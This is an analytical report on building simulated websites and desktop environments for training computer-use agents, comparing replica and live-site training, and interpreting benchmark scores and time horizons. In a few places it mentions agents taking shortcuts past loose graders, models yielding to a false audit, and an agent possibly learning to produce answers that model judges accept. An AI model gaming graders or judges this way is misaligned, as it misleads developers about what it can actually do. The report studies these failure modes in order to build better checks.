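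5. **Vote.** Several models from different families review the task. They may reject it or reword the instruction, but they may not change the setup or the grader. Here they might ask for the instruction to say whether replies count as emails about the deadline.
6. **Trial.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times. The grader scores each attempt, and another model judges the final screenshot. If their scores differ too much, the grading agent has to revise the grader. The system drops the task if every attempt fails, and keeps only some of the tasks that Claude solves without difficulty.

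During training, each rollout gets its own session with the same 20 emails.

The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial another 1,278, together 12% of those that had passed the loop. The trial is good at finding impossible tasks and graders that are too strict. It is less likely to find a grader that is too loose, because a capable model usually does the work properly, and even a loose grader marks proper work correctly. The expenses grader, for example, would give a wrong result only when an agent took a shortcut.

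### Results of training on CUA-Gym

Wang and colleagues trained two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, versions of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. In a warm-up stage, they trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks, with 16 rollouts per group. They subtracted the group's average score from each rollout's score but didn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing exaggerates tiny differences when nearly all rollouts score the same.

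| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Larger model, OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Smaller model, WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Larger model, WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After the warm-up alone, in which it learned to copy a stronger model, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly less than before. Its net gain therefore came from reinforcement learning. The warm-up may still have made that later training more effective, but all the runs compared began with it, so the two contributions can't be separated.

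Training on more tasks also helped. In runs on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the model trained on the largest set reached the highest peak performance and was still improving when its run ended.

The two tests measure different aspects of the generated environments. OSWorld uses programs such as LibreOffice, and CUA-Gym contains thousands of tasks in the real versions of those programs. Only about 14% of CUA-Gym's tasks involve a replica. The OSWorld gains are therefore mainly evidence that the generated tasks and graders work. WebArena is a better test of the replicas because its sites were new to the models, and the gains there were smaller. The larger model's gain of two points would be about 16 tasks on WebArena's full set of 812. Wang and colleagues did each of the largest runs only once, so that gain could be chance.

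Training a model on the tasks cost far more than generating them. Generating the 10,858 tasks cost about $4,700, or $0.43 each. A full training run on the smaller model took 192 Nvidia H200 chips about five days, or 23,000 chip-hours, which comes to about $58,000 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The 2,000 virtual machines would add about $50,000 if they cost the same per hour as those used to build the tasks.

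### Ten environments or eighty

Developers who can generate environments cheaply need to know whether to make more environments or more tasks in each one. Wang and colleagues tested this with imitation learning, because repeating the reinforcement learning would have cost too much. They trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts in the web replicas, then measured the result on OSWorld-Verified.

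| | 3,000 attempts | 6,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 environments | Lowest score | Not tested |
| 80 environments | Modest improvement | Substantially larger improvement |

With the number of attempts fixed at 3,000, going from 10 to 80 environments helped a little. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 in the 80 environments helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more attempts alone can't replace variety, but the experiment doesn't support this because they didn't train a model on 6,000 attempts in 10 environments. Such a model might have matched the best one.

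Variety also seems to have helped less here than in *Gym-Anything*, where doubling the number of applications helped about as much as doubling the tasks in each. The tests may explain the difference. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their model on the applications in the full training set, so each added application prepared it directly for part of the test. In this experiment, the added environments were websites, while the test used mostly desktop programs. Variety may help more when the new environments resemble the software an agent will use, but this experiment didn't test that.

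### Cloned websites with self-set tasks

VeriEnv, which Chae and colleagues presented in March 2026, clones real websites from screenshots. A coding agent running GPT-5.2 writes the pages, the server and the database for each clone, then operates the site in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. It also writes a library of Python commands that can query the database directly. Each site and its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to generate. The collection has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, so it cost about $540 in total.

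The library lets a model set tasks whose answers a program can compute. On the clone of apartments.com, one task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and price of the cheapest. The model also writes a short program that uses the library to run the same search. The grader takes the program's output as the correct answer, unless the program fails, which may mean the task is impossible on that site.

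One model therefore writes both the task and the check, which CUA-Gym forbids. The risk is probably smaller here, because the answer comes from existing data rather than a solved state the model constructed. But a faulty query produces a wrong answer that looks as certain as a correct one.

The four students judged 76% of the graders correct and 90% of the tasks possible. If grader errors and impossible tasks occur independently, about a third of the tasks are unusable. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the checking programs reliably finds the grader errors caused by faulty resets. Logging in to the sites worked 95% of the time, but searching them worked only 81% of the time, and a broken search makes the apartment task impossible.

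The agent attempts the tasks and learns by imitating its own successes, and later rounds add new tasks and attempts to the training data. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 of the sites, excluding any that appeared in the tests. On WebArena-Lite, a shorter version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B improved by 9.1 points. Training Qwen3-4B on either of two existing datasets lowered its score, by 1.8 and 4.2 points. The trained models were still weak, since even GPT-4o, a much older commercial model, scored 31.5%.

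These results also come from imitation, so they don't show how well the graders would hold up in reinforcement learning.

### A simulated person's computer

A task in CUA-Gym or VeriEnv starts from records made for that task or website, but a real user's computer contains weeks of unrelated emails, purchases and files. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also generate this unrelated history in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, released in October. They use only models with freely available weights, mainly GLM-5.2.

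A coding agent invents a person, such as a technician in Minneapolis who installs screens for a sports bar and a church. It then plans the person's life one day at a time and writes a program to add each day's records. The system runs every program twice from the previous day's state and keeps the new state only if the two results are identical. The agent must therefore write dates as fixed values and avoid random record numbers. Requiring identical results guards against the kind of reset error that spoiled many of VeriEnv's graders.

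The result is 36 people and 640 saved days. By a person's last day, the computer holds an average of about 172,000 database records and 50 local files. The typical starting state is 52,400 tokens long when written out as text, compared with 1,100 for CUA-Gym.

Every task requires the agent to use websites through a browser, work with files through typed commands, and reach services such as messaging through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets models call other programs. The 15 websites are copies from an existing project called WebHarbor. In one task, the sports bar's owner has approved an order in a chat. The agent must compare a stock list, a parts list and a PDF to rank surge protectors, then put the best one in an online shopping basket and tell a colleague. Two products have identical specifications, and only the photos show which one has a white case and a digital display.

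### Testing the tasks before training

Six agents attempt each candidate task, three of them with a hint. The system accepts the task if it passes five checks:

- A grading program, a model that reads the evidence and an agent that inspects the computer all give the same verdict on each attempt.
- The grading program fails the untouched starting state.
- At least one attempt succeeds.
- At least one of the attempts without a hint fails, so the task isn't too easy.
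- The inspecting agent keeps its verdict when told, falsely, that an independent audit reached the opposite one.

The false audit is there because models tend to agree with what people tell them. An agent that accepts the false audit might also "repair" a correct grader. About 53% of the candidates passed all the checks, which left 341 tasks.

To measure how much each check matters, Wang, Wu and colleagues generated tasks without it and had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, imitate successful attempts at them. The middle column below averages their results on three outside tests:

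| Training data | Outside tests | The project's own test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 0.4 |
| All five checks | 35.3 | 21.6 |
| Without agreement between judges | 28.8 | 3.8 |
| Without the check of the starting state | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| Without the difficulty check | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Without the false audit | 32.7 | 13.6 |
| Without requiring a success | 33.7 | 15.9 |

Without agreement between the judges, training did not improve results on the outside tests. The smaller differences are less certain because results on individual tests varied a lot. On OSWorld-Verified, for instance, the model trained with all five checks scored 17.2, slightly below the untrained model, while the one trained without the false audit scored 24.1.

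Testing tasks this carefully takes a lot of computation. The generating agent processed about 70 million input tokens per accepted task, compared with about 10,000 for CUA-Gym. At the Claude prices that Wang and colleagues paid, each task would cost about $226, which is within the range for tasks written by people. The real cost was probably much lower, since Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the model on their own eight chips and much of the input must have been repeated text. Still, the $0.43 task was tested less carefully, so the two costs are for very different products.

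The tasks are hard even for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of the 33 test tasks on a single attempt, and failed nine of them in all eight attempts. At least one agent had solved each task, so none of the nine is impossible, although an overly strict grader could account for some of the failures.

### How much came from the stronger model

Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on GLM-5.2's successful attempts at 100 tasks, using at most one attempt per task, and then used reinforcement learning on another 208 tasks. Its average score on eight outside tests rose from 42.8 to 53.4, and the 4B model's rose from 21.8 to 30.0. The larger model improved from 33.2 to 49.2 on a sample of OSWorld-Verified and from 53.5% to 67.3% on part of WebArena.

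These are bigger gains than CUA-Gym's, from far fewer tasks, but the projects used different base models and different tools. The warm-up also played a very different part:

| Project and test | Before training | After warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | About 53% | 62.1% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, shared tasks from eight tests | 38.7% | 46.2% | 48.4% |

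In the October project, 7.5 of the 9.7 points came from imitating GLM-5.2. Reinforcement learning without this warm-up averaged 48.1 on the eight tests, about halfway between the untrained model and the fully trained one. The untrained model was too weak for most of the new tasks. It failed all four attempts at about 82% of the project's own test tasks, and a model learns almost nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The warm-up also taught it to move between the browser, commands and services more often, as GLM-5.2 does. Qwen3.5 was already fairly good at OSWorld, which may be why it had less to learn from Claude.

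The agents hardly practised using the screen. Actions in the graphical interface fell from 16.3% of the larger model's tool calls to 4.3% after the warm-up and 1.6% after reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better use of commands, as it did in *CUA-Universe*. Training brought no clear gain on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks.

The graders agreed with the majority of several model judges on 95 of 100 attempts. However, one of those judges was GLM-5.2, which had also written the graders, and the comparison included no human verdicts. The generating agent's notes also record faults in the websites. Some pages reported saving an item when nothing had reached the database, which made the task impossible.

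Wang, Wu and colleagues also used 200 CUA-Gym tasks as one of their outside tests, and their larger model's score on these rose from 53.7 to 66.0. The public version of CUA-Gym that they downloaded had 10,910 tasks in 42 environments, about a third of the tasks and fewer than half of the environments that Wang and colleagues describe.

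## Whether practice in replicas carries over to real software

Replicas ease the shortage only if agents that practise in them also get better at using the real software. Training in CUA-Gym's replicas brought small gains on WebArena, and agents trained on some desktop programs improved much less on other programs. Neither result compares a copy with its original, but two studies from 2026 do.

### What a replica leaves out

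A coding agent that rebuilds a website can copy only what reaches the browser. *WebAnything* (2026) has rebuilt 244 real sites this way, without access to the software on their servers, so it must infer how that software behaves. The coding agent may see a checkout page without seeing what happens when a bank declines the card, or when two people edit the same record.

Replicas also tend to be too tidy and stable. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections to its generated sites because WebArena and similar environments omit them. Real sites get redesigned, so *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of each site.

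Some of the losses are defects. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu, Gou and colleagues, 2026), the project that supplied the websites for the simulated computers in the previous section, inspected 26 replicas built by coding agents. Thirteen had visual faults, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow features, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often overlooked these faults, which people spotted easily.

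The finished collection has 153 sites, and 57 volunteers worked on it for about five months. Each site went through two or three reviews of one to two hours, so the reviews alone took roughly 300 to 900 hours. The sites look much more like the real web than CUA-Gym's replicas do. They average 1,320 images each, compared with fewer than one in CUA-Gym's. Interactive maps and live price displays are still approximations.

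Amazon AGI Lab advises developers to reproduce every layer of a site, from the response to a click down to the behaviour of the underlying system. Page structure and scripts should work as they do on the open web, and the site should hold many varied records. If some buttons are dummies, the agent learns only one working route and fails when something unexpected happens. Tasks should also require the agent to use this detail. "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" forces it to filter, compare prices across several pages and check the size, whereas "Buy a shirt" doesn't. The advice comes from a lab that trains such agents, but it includes no measurements of how much each layer matters.

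### Echoverse and the case for depth

Microsoft researchers tried to measure whether practice in replicas carries over to real software in *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026). They argue that coding agents can now produce environments in bulk, so the limit is now what each environment contains rather than how many there are. They test three properties: how deep an environment is, whether it targets something the agent fails at, and whether it improves along with the model.

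By their definition, an environment is deep if an agent can use the interface to complete every workflow the tasks require, and if each workflow leaves an effect that a grader can check. A booking site where the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. The data must also stay consistent across screens and users. For example, cancelling a meeting between two people must remove it from both their calendars.

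Ten of Echoverse's twelve environments are applications such as email, banking, health records and code hosting. The other two each provide practice with one kind of control, date pickers in one and search filters in the other. Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GPT-5.4's 21,009 successful attempts. They tested the trained model in Echoverse and on two sets of tasks on live websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on more than 100 sites.

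| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Echoverse's own 14 test sets | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, ordinary browser | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| WebVoyager, hosted browser | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, ordinary browser | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, hosted browser | 40.5% | 43.4% |

Training raised the model's score by 31 points in the replicas and by 3 to 8 points on live sites. The live gains probably understate what the model learned, because the live tests mostly involve finding public information, while Echoverse mostly trains agents to change records in accounts they have logged in to. The table also shows that live testing is noisy. Switching to a hosted browser service, which gets past many blocks on automated visitors, raised the trained model's WebVoyager score by 16 points, three times as much as the training did.

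To test depth, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow and a deep environment for each of two live sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model scored 80%, the one trained on shallow environments 75% and the one trained on deep environments 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so a five-point difference is one or two tasks. Pandya and colleagues conclude only that training on a shallow environment can be worse than not training at all. The deep environments also came with longer tasks whose steps depended on each other, so the improvement may have come as much from the tasks as from the software.

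For targeting, they generated 100 pages with six types of date picker and tested the model on ten other types, including scroll wheels and fiscal-quarter pickers. They did the same with search filters.

| Controls in training | Unfamiliar date pickers | Unfamiliar filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

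The model learned more than the layouts it had practised on. But training on filters helped with unfamiliar date pickers almost as much as training on date pickers did. Pandya and colleagues take this to mean that the two skills reinforce each other. The result also suggests that most of the gain came from general practice at operating pages, and only a few points from practising on the type of control being tested. Amazon AGI Lab similarly found that training on mathematics and coding alone often improved results on web tasks.

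### Repairing the environment along with the model

The third property is what Pandya and colleagues call co-evolution. When an attempt fails, the fault may lie with the agent, the application, the task or the grader. Their system sorts this out before the failure influences training:

1. Checking agents examine the failed attempts and look for faults in the application, task or grader.
2. Other agents group failures that seem to share a cause.
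3. Repair agents fix the cause, test the result and undo any fix that breaks something else. They may not make a task less demanding just to raise the pass rate.
4. Failures on tasks that are sound show what the agent still needs to learn.

On the lodging site, EchoStay, a faulty guest-count control prevented agents from completing many bookings. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. On a forum replica, agents had failed all 37 tasks in a set, but they solved 36 of them after repairs to the interface and faster loading.

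A model trained on the first version of EchoStay scored 16.2%, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5%. But each model was tested in the version it was trained on, so part of the difference may come from the repaired version no longer blocking correct bookings. Testing both models in the repaired version would show how much more the second one had learned.

In Echoverse, adding environments helped, and the model did best on WebVoyager with the full set. But increasing the training data from 6,400 to about 20,000 attempts in the same environments hardly changed the WebVoyager score (54.8% to 55.6%) and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 40.1% to 37.2%. Depth seems to determine whether an environment is worth adding, but developers still need many of them.

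Pandya and colleagues also used five of the environments for reinforcement learning, which raised the model's success rate on 125 unseen tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. They didn't report how that model did on live sites. Their grader doesn't penalize changes the task didn't call for, so it misses unwanted side effects.

### Training on live sites

Some researchers avoid the problem of transfer by training on the real web. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 300,000 tasks on about 128,000 websites. The researchers can't check results in those sites' databases, so they use a model to determine rewards. GPT-4o lists the facts that a correct attempt must establish, such as that a removal firm is in Honolulu and has the highest rating there. It then checks each fact against selected screenshots and the agent's answer, and rewards the attempt only if every fact passes. On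 80 attempts with human labels, using the lists made the judge accept fewer incorrect attempts but reject more correct ones.

Bai and colleagues can't restore the sites either, but this matters less for their training method than for most. It reinforces successful attempts without comparing attempts at the same task, so the attempts don't need to start from the same state. The researchers chose the method for its stability and speed, but the agent learns nothing from its failures.

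The method raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites that were absent from training. Variety mattered here too. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas and changed nothing else, the best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. More sites blocked the agent as training went on, and the system had to keep a list of sites to avoid.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did compare groups of attempts on live sites. They left out unstable sites, retried pages that failed to load, and recorded whether the site or the agent had caused each failure. A GPT-4.1 judge supplied the rewards and cost about $545 per training run. After a short warm-up and training on about 2,200 tasks, their four-billion-parameter model scored 74.1% on WebVoyager and 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Group comparisons probably work on the live web because most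 of these tasks only involve looking something up, so one attempt changes little that could affect the next.

Browser Use, which sells browser agents, argues that replicas leave out what makes the live web hard. The company has an interest in that view because it holds the rights to sell tasks derived from its customers' requests. In *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, Yue describes how the company selects these tasks. Of every 1,000 requests it samples, about 130 are suitable, 121 remain after personal data is removed, 48 are possible and hard enough, and about 39 pass the final checks.

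A grader for such a task is hard to write because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Browser Use first had a judge read one attempt at a time and update a rubric after each. If an agent wrongly but confidently reported seven listings on a page, the judge could add that number to the rubric as a fact and would then mark correct answers wrong. On hard tasks, the judge was still changing the rubric after 59% of attempts in the ninth round.

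The company now has nine models attempt each task twice. An agent reads all 18 attempts, checks disputed facts on the live site and records the date of each check. The company then grades the same recorded attempts repeatedly and rewrites any criterion whose verdict keeps changing. According to Yue, fewer than 1% of verdicts now change. This makes the grading repeatable, but a grader can still make the same mistake every time. The website can also change between attempts. Yue gives no results for a model trained on these tasks.

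Browser Use also drops any task that would submit a form, make a purchase or do something else that can't be undone, which rules out filing an expense claim. Live sites give an agent realistic practice at finding information, but much of the office work that developers want to automate consists of changing records.

### The same agent on the copy and the original

*WebHarbor* compares four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on replicas of the same sites:

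| Agent | Live sites | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% |

Every agent did better on the replicas, which don't block visitors or go out of date. The ranking is the same in both columns, though two rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24. The gap ranges from 4 to 19 points, so a replica score is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed on the real site.

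The more important comparison is between training on replicas and training on live sites. *WebHarbor* uses the same warmed-up starting model, training method and kind of judge as Yang and colleagues, but replaces the live sites with replicas. It excludes WebVoyager's 15 sites from training.

| Test | Scored by | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | Model judge | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
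| Online-Mind2Web, live | Model judge | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | Program | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| *WebHarbor*'s test set | Program | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

On the first two tests, the model that practised on replicas beat the one that practised on the real web. That difference is uncertain, because the live-site scores for the other two models come from Yang and colleagues' paper, published five months earlier, and the sites may have changed since. But the replica-trained model's gains over the starting model, of more than 20 points, are probably too large for such changes to explain fully.

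In the last two rows, where a program checks the result, practice in replicas added only 2.7 and 0.9 points. On *WebHarbor*'s test set, the agent's score rose from 35.5% to 41.5% when a model judged the results, but barely improved when a program checked them. The training rewards also came from a model judge, so the agent may have partly learned to produce answers that judges accept. The programs may also be rejecting some correct work. Live training lowered both program-checked scores, perhaps because looking up public information gave the agent no practice at changing records.

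*GUI-GENESIS* provides a second comparison, on 149 tasks in small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. People judged the results on the real apps, while programs scored those on the replicas.

| Agent | Tasks solved in real apps | Tasks solved in replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55 | 58 |
| Trained in real apps | 61 | 66 |
| Trained in replicas | 63 | 73 |

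After practice in replicas, the agent solved 15 more tasks in the replicas and eight more in the real apps, so roughly half of the gain carried over. Practice in replicas beat practice in the real apps by only two tasks. The paper attributes this difference to noise in real-world training, including slow connections, unstable apps and an unreliable model judge. Programs graded the tasks in the replicas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the replicas from the effect of a better grader.

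Both studies used small or medium-sized models on consumer software. GPT-6 Astra already passes 87% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks, so the strongest models may gain little more from training in replicas like these. Neither study covers large business systems such as Salesforce or Epic, where developers most need replicas.

Researchers could get closer with software they can host themselves, such as GitLab, a code-hosting system. A coding agent would build a replica from screenshots and documentation alone, as it would have to for Salesforce. The researchers would then make the comparison suggested earlier for substitute programs, with equal numbers of attempts and the same grader for both models. The test would consist of new tasks in the original, including an installation with unfamiliar settings and permissions. The result would be

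share carried over = (replica-trained score − starting score) / (original-trained score − starting score)

If the starting model scored 40%, the replica-trained model 52% and the model trained on the original 60%, then the replica-trained model would have gained 12 points to the other's 20, and 60% of the benefit would have carried over. Noise probably handicapped the model trained on the original in both existing studies, but it wouldn't here because GitLab can be reset.

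### Replicas first, real software later

A developer could also start training in replicas and move to real software near the end. This makes sense because an untrained agent needs the most attempts and makes the most dangerous mistakes. Once the agent is more capable, it could practice with real pop-ups, delays and redesigns in far fewer attempts.

None of the studies above tests this order. Microsoft's earlier Fara agents learned from both live sites and early versions of the Echoverse environments, but Pandya and colleagues don't separate the contribution of each. If a final stage on live sites consists only of looking things up, the agent may lose some of its skill at changing records, as the live-trained model in *WebHarbor* seems to have done. Keeping some replica tasks in that stage would probably guard against this. Practice at changing records in the real product would require test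 accounts that the software's owner allows the developer to reset.

Real software may be more useful for finding gaps in the replicas than for large amounts of training. If an agent keeps failing on a live site's date picker, the developer can add that design to a replica, where later models can practise on it thousands of times.

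## The gap between computer use and coding over time

In the second half of 2026, the top scores for computer-use agents were about 90% on one benchmark and under 50% on another, so percentages can't show how far these agents trail coding agents. In March 2025, METR introduced a common unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

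### How a time horizon is fitted

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experienced professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

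p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 for METR's software tasks, where the slope averages about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

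The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. METR's professionals start without the background an employee would have, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire.

The curve doesn't show that success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

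### The gap in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the best baseline for comparing computer use with coding. METR estimated time horizons from published results on nine benchmarks, without running new experiments. On scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

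We can convert a ratio like this into a delay by counting doublings. A factor of 50 is log₂ 50 = 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. Factors of 40 and 100 give 21 and 27 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind.

The estimate for OSWorld was weak, and METR described its uncertainty about it as high. When METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it could estimate both the horizon and the slope. For OSWorld it had only each model's overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would give that score. METR took the human times from the lengths of demonstrations and divided them by 0.72, because people had completed only 72% of the tasks.

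The assumed slope matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose every OSWorld task takes a person two minutes, which is about the median. A model that scores 86% then has a horizon of 16 minutes if the slope is 0.6, six minutes if it is 1.2, and more than two hours if it is 0.3.

Equal ratios may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian didn't examine computer use, but if computer-use tasks have a similar flat stretch, a gap between two and 100 minutes would represent a smaller difference in ability than 5.6 doublings suggests.

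### Software horizons in November 2026

METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) since GPT-2, so recent progress has been nearly twice as fast as the long-run average.

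Those horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a 27-hour horizon on mostly software tasks doesn't extend to every kind of work, even within AI research.

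### What the rise in OSWorld scores measures

OSWorld has the longest record of computer-use scores. The scores below come from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and a related page on the same site, the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the OSWorld team's official results.

| Date | Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | OSWorld, screenshots only |
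| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OSWorld-Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | OSWorld-Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified |

The best specialised agent on the official list reached 90.2%. Human testers completed 72% of the original tasks, though many of the tasks and graders have since changed.

Progress was large, but some of it may be progress in coding. Epoch AI went through every OSWorld task when the best scores were still just under 70%. About 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model could replace much of the clicking with commands or Python scripts. One task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a few lines of Python have the same effect, and the grader checks only the finished file.

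Models with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those restricted to the interface. Claude Fable 5 had no separate coding tool when it scored 86%, but a model that controls a desktop can usually open a terminal and run code there.

The tasks are also short. Half of them require six actions or fewer, and only about 12% require more than 20. Often the hardest part is working out what the instruction means. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. An agent that guesses wrong fails even if it carries out that interpretation perfectly.

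OSWorld also has little room left to measure improvement. Epoch estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so a score near 90% may be close to the practical maximum. Scores could go somewhat higher because some faulty graders are too lenient. In one task, the agent has to zoom out a little, and the grader accepts an unreadable zoom level of 10%. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, and the OSWorld team had changed the instructions of another tenth since its repairs in July 2025. Differences of a few points between scores from different dates therefore mean little.

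### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not a trend

The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. When the benchmark opened in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of its 108 tasks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6%. Huxiu's account of the launch, *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), described this score as a completion rate, which would mean that the rate had more than tripled in three months.

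The two figures measure different things. OpenAI used an offline subset of the tasks (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Steel's leaderboard, which records the conditions behind each published score, lists 72.6% as a partial-credit score.

| | Claude Opus 4.8, June | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 20.6% | Not published |
| Average partial credit | 54.8% | 72.6% |
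| Tasks used | All 108 | Offline subset |
| Task release | 24 June | 8 August |
| Tested by | The benchmark's creators | OpenAI |
| Effort setting | Maximum | Whichever scored highest |

On the same metric, the increase is about 18 points instead of 52. Some of that increase may come from the subset, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on it and about 63% in tests reported without that restriction.

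The two metrics can differ widely because a single missed checkpoint prevents full completion. Suppose an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, independently of the others. Its partial score would average 95%, but it would fully complete only about 25% of such tasks (0.95²⁷). In practice, failures cluster, so agents complete some tasks perfectly and do badly on others.

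Snorkel AI's leaderboard, run by a research partner of the benchmark, gives both scores for several models. Here are its results alongside those from the companies:

| Model | Fully completed | Partial credit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's creators |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
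| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not published | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |

Systems with partial scores of 68–73% fully completed 28–39% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra probably falls in or near that range.

Even the same model can get very different scores. Snorkel lists a second result for Claude Opus 5, also at maximum effort, with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit. The 13-point difference in full completion is larger than the differences between many models ranked next to each other. Snorkel doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a change in the task release.

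Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the computer. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 send several actions at once raised its full completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6% and its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent combine clicks with commands sent directly to the machine. For the part of the grading that requires a model, it uses the agent's own model, Qwen3.7-Plus, instead of the benchmark's original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A higher score from such a system could reflect better access to files or a more lenient judge.

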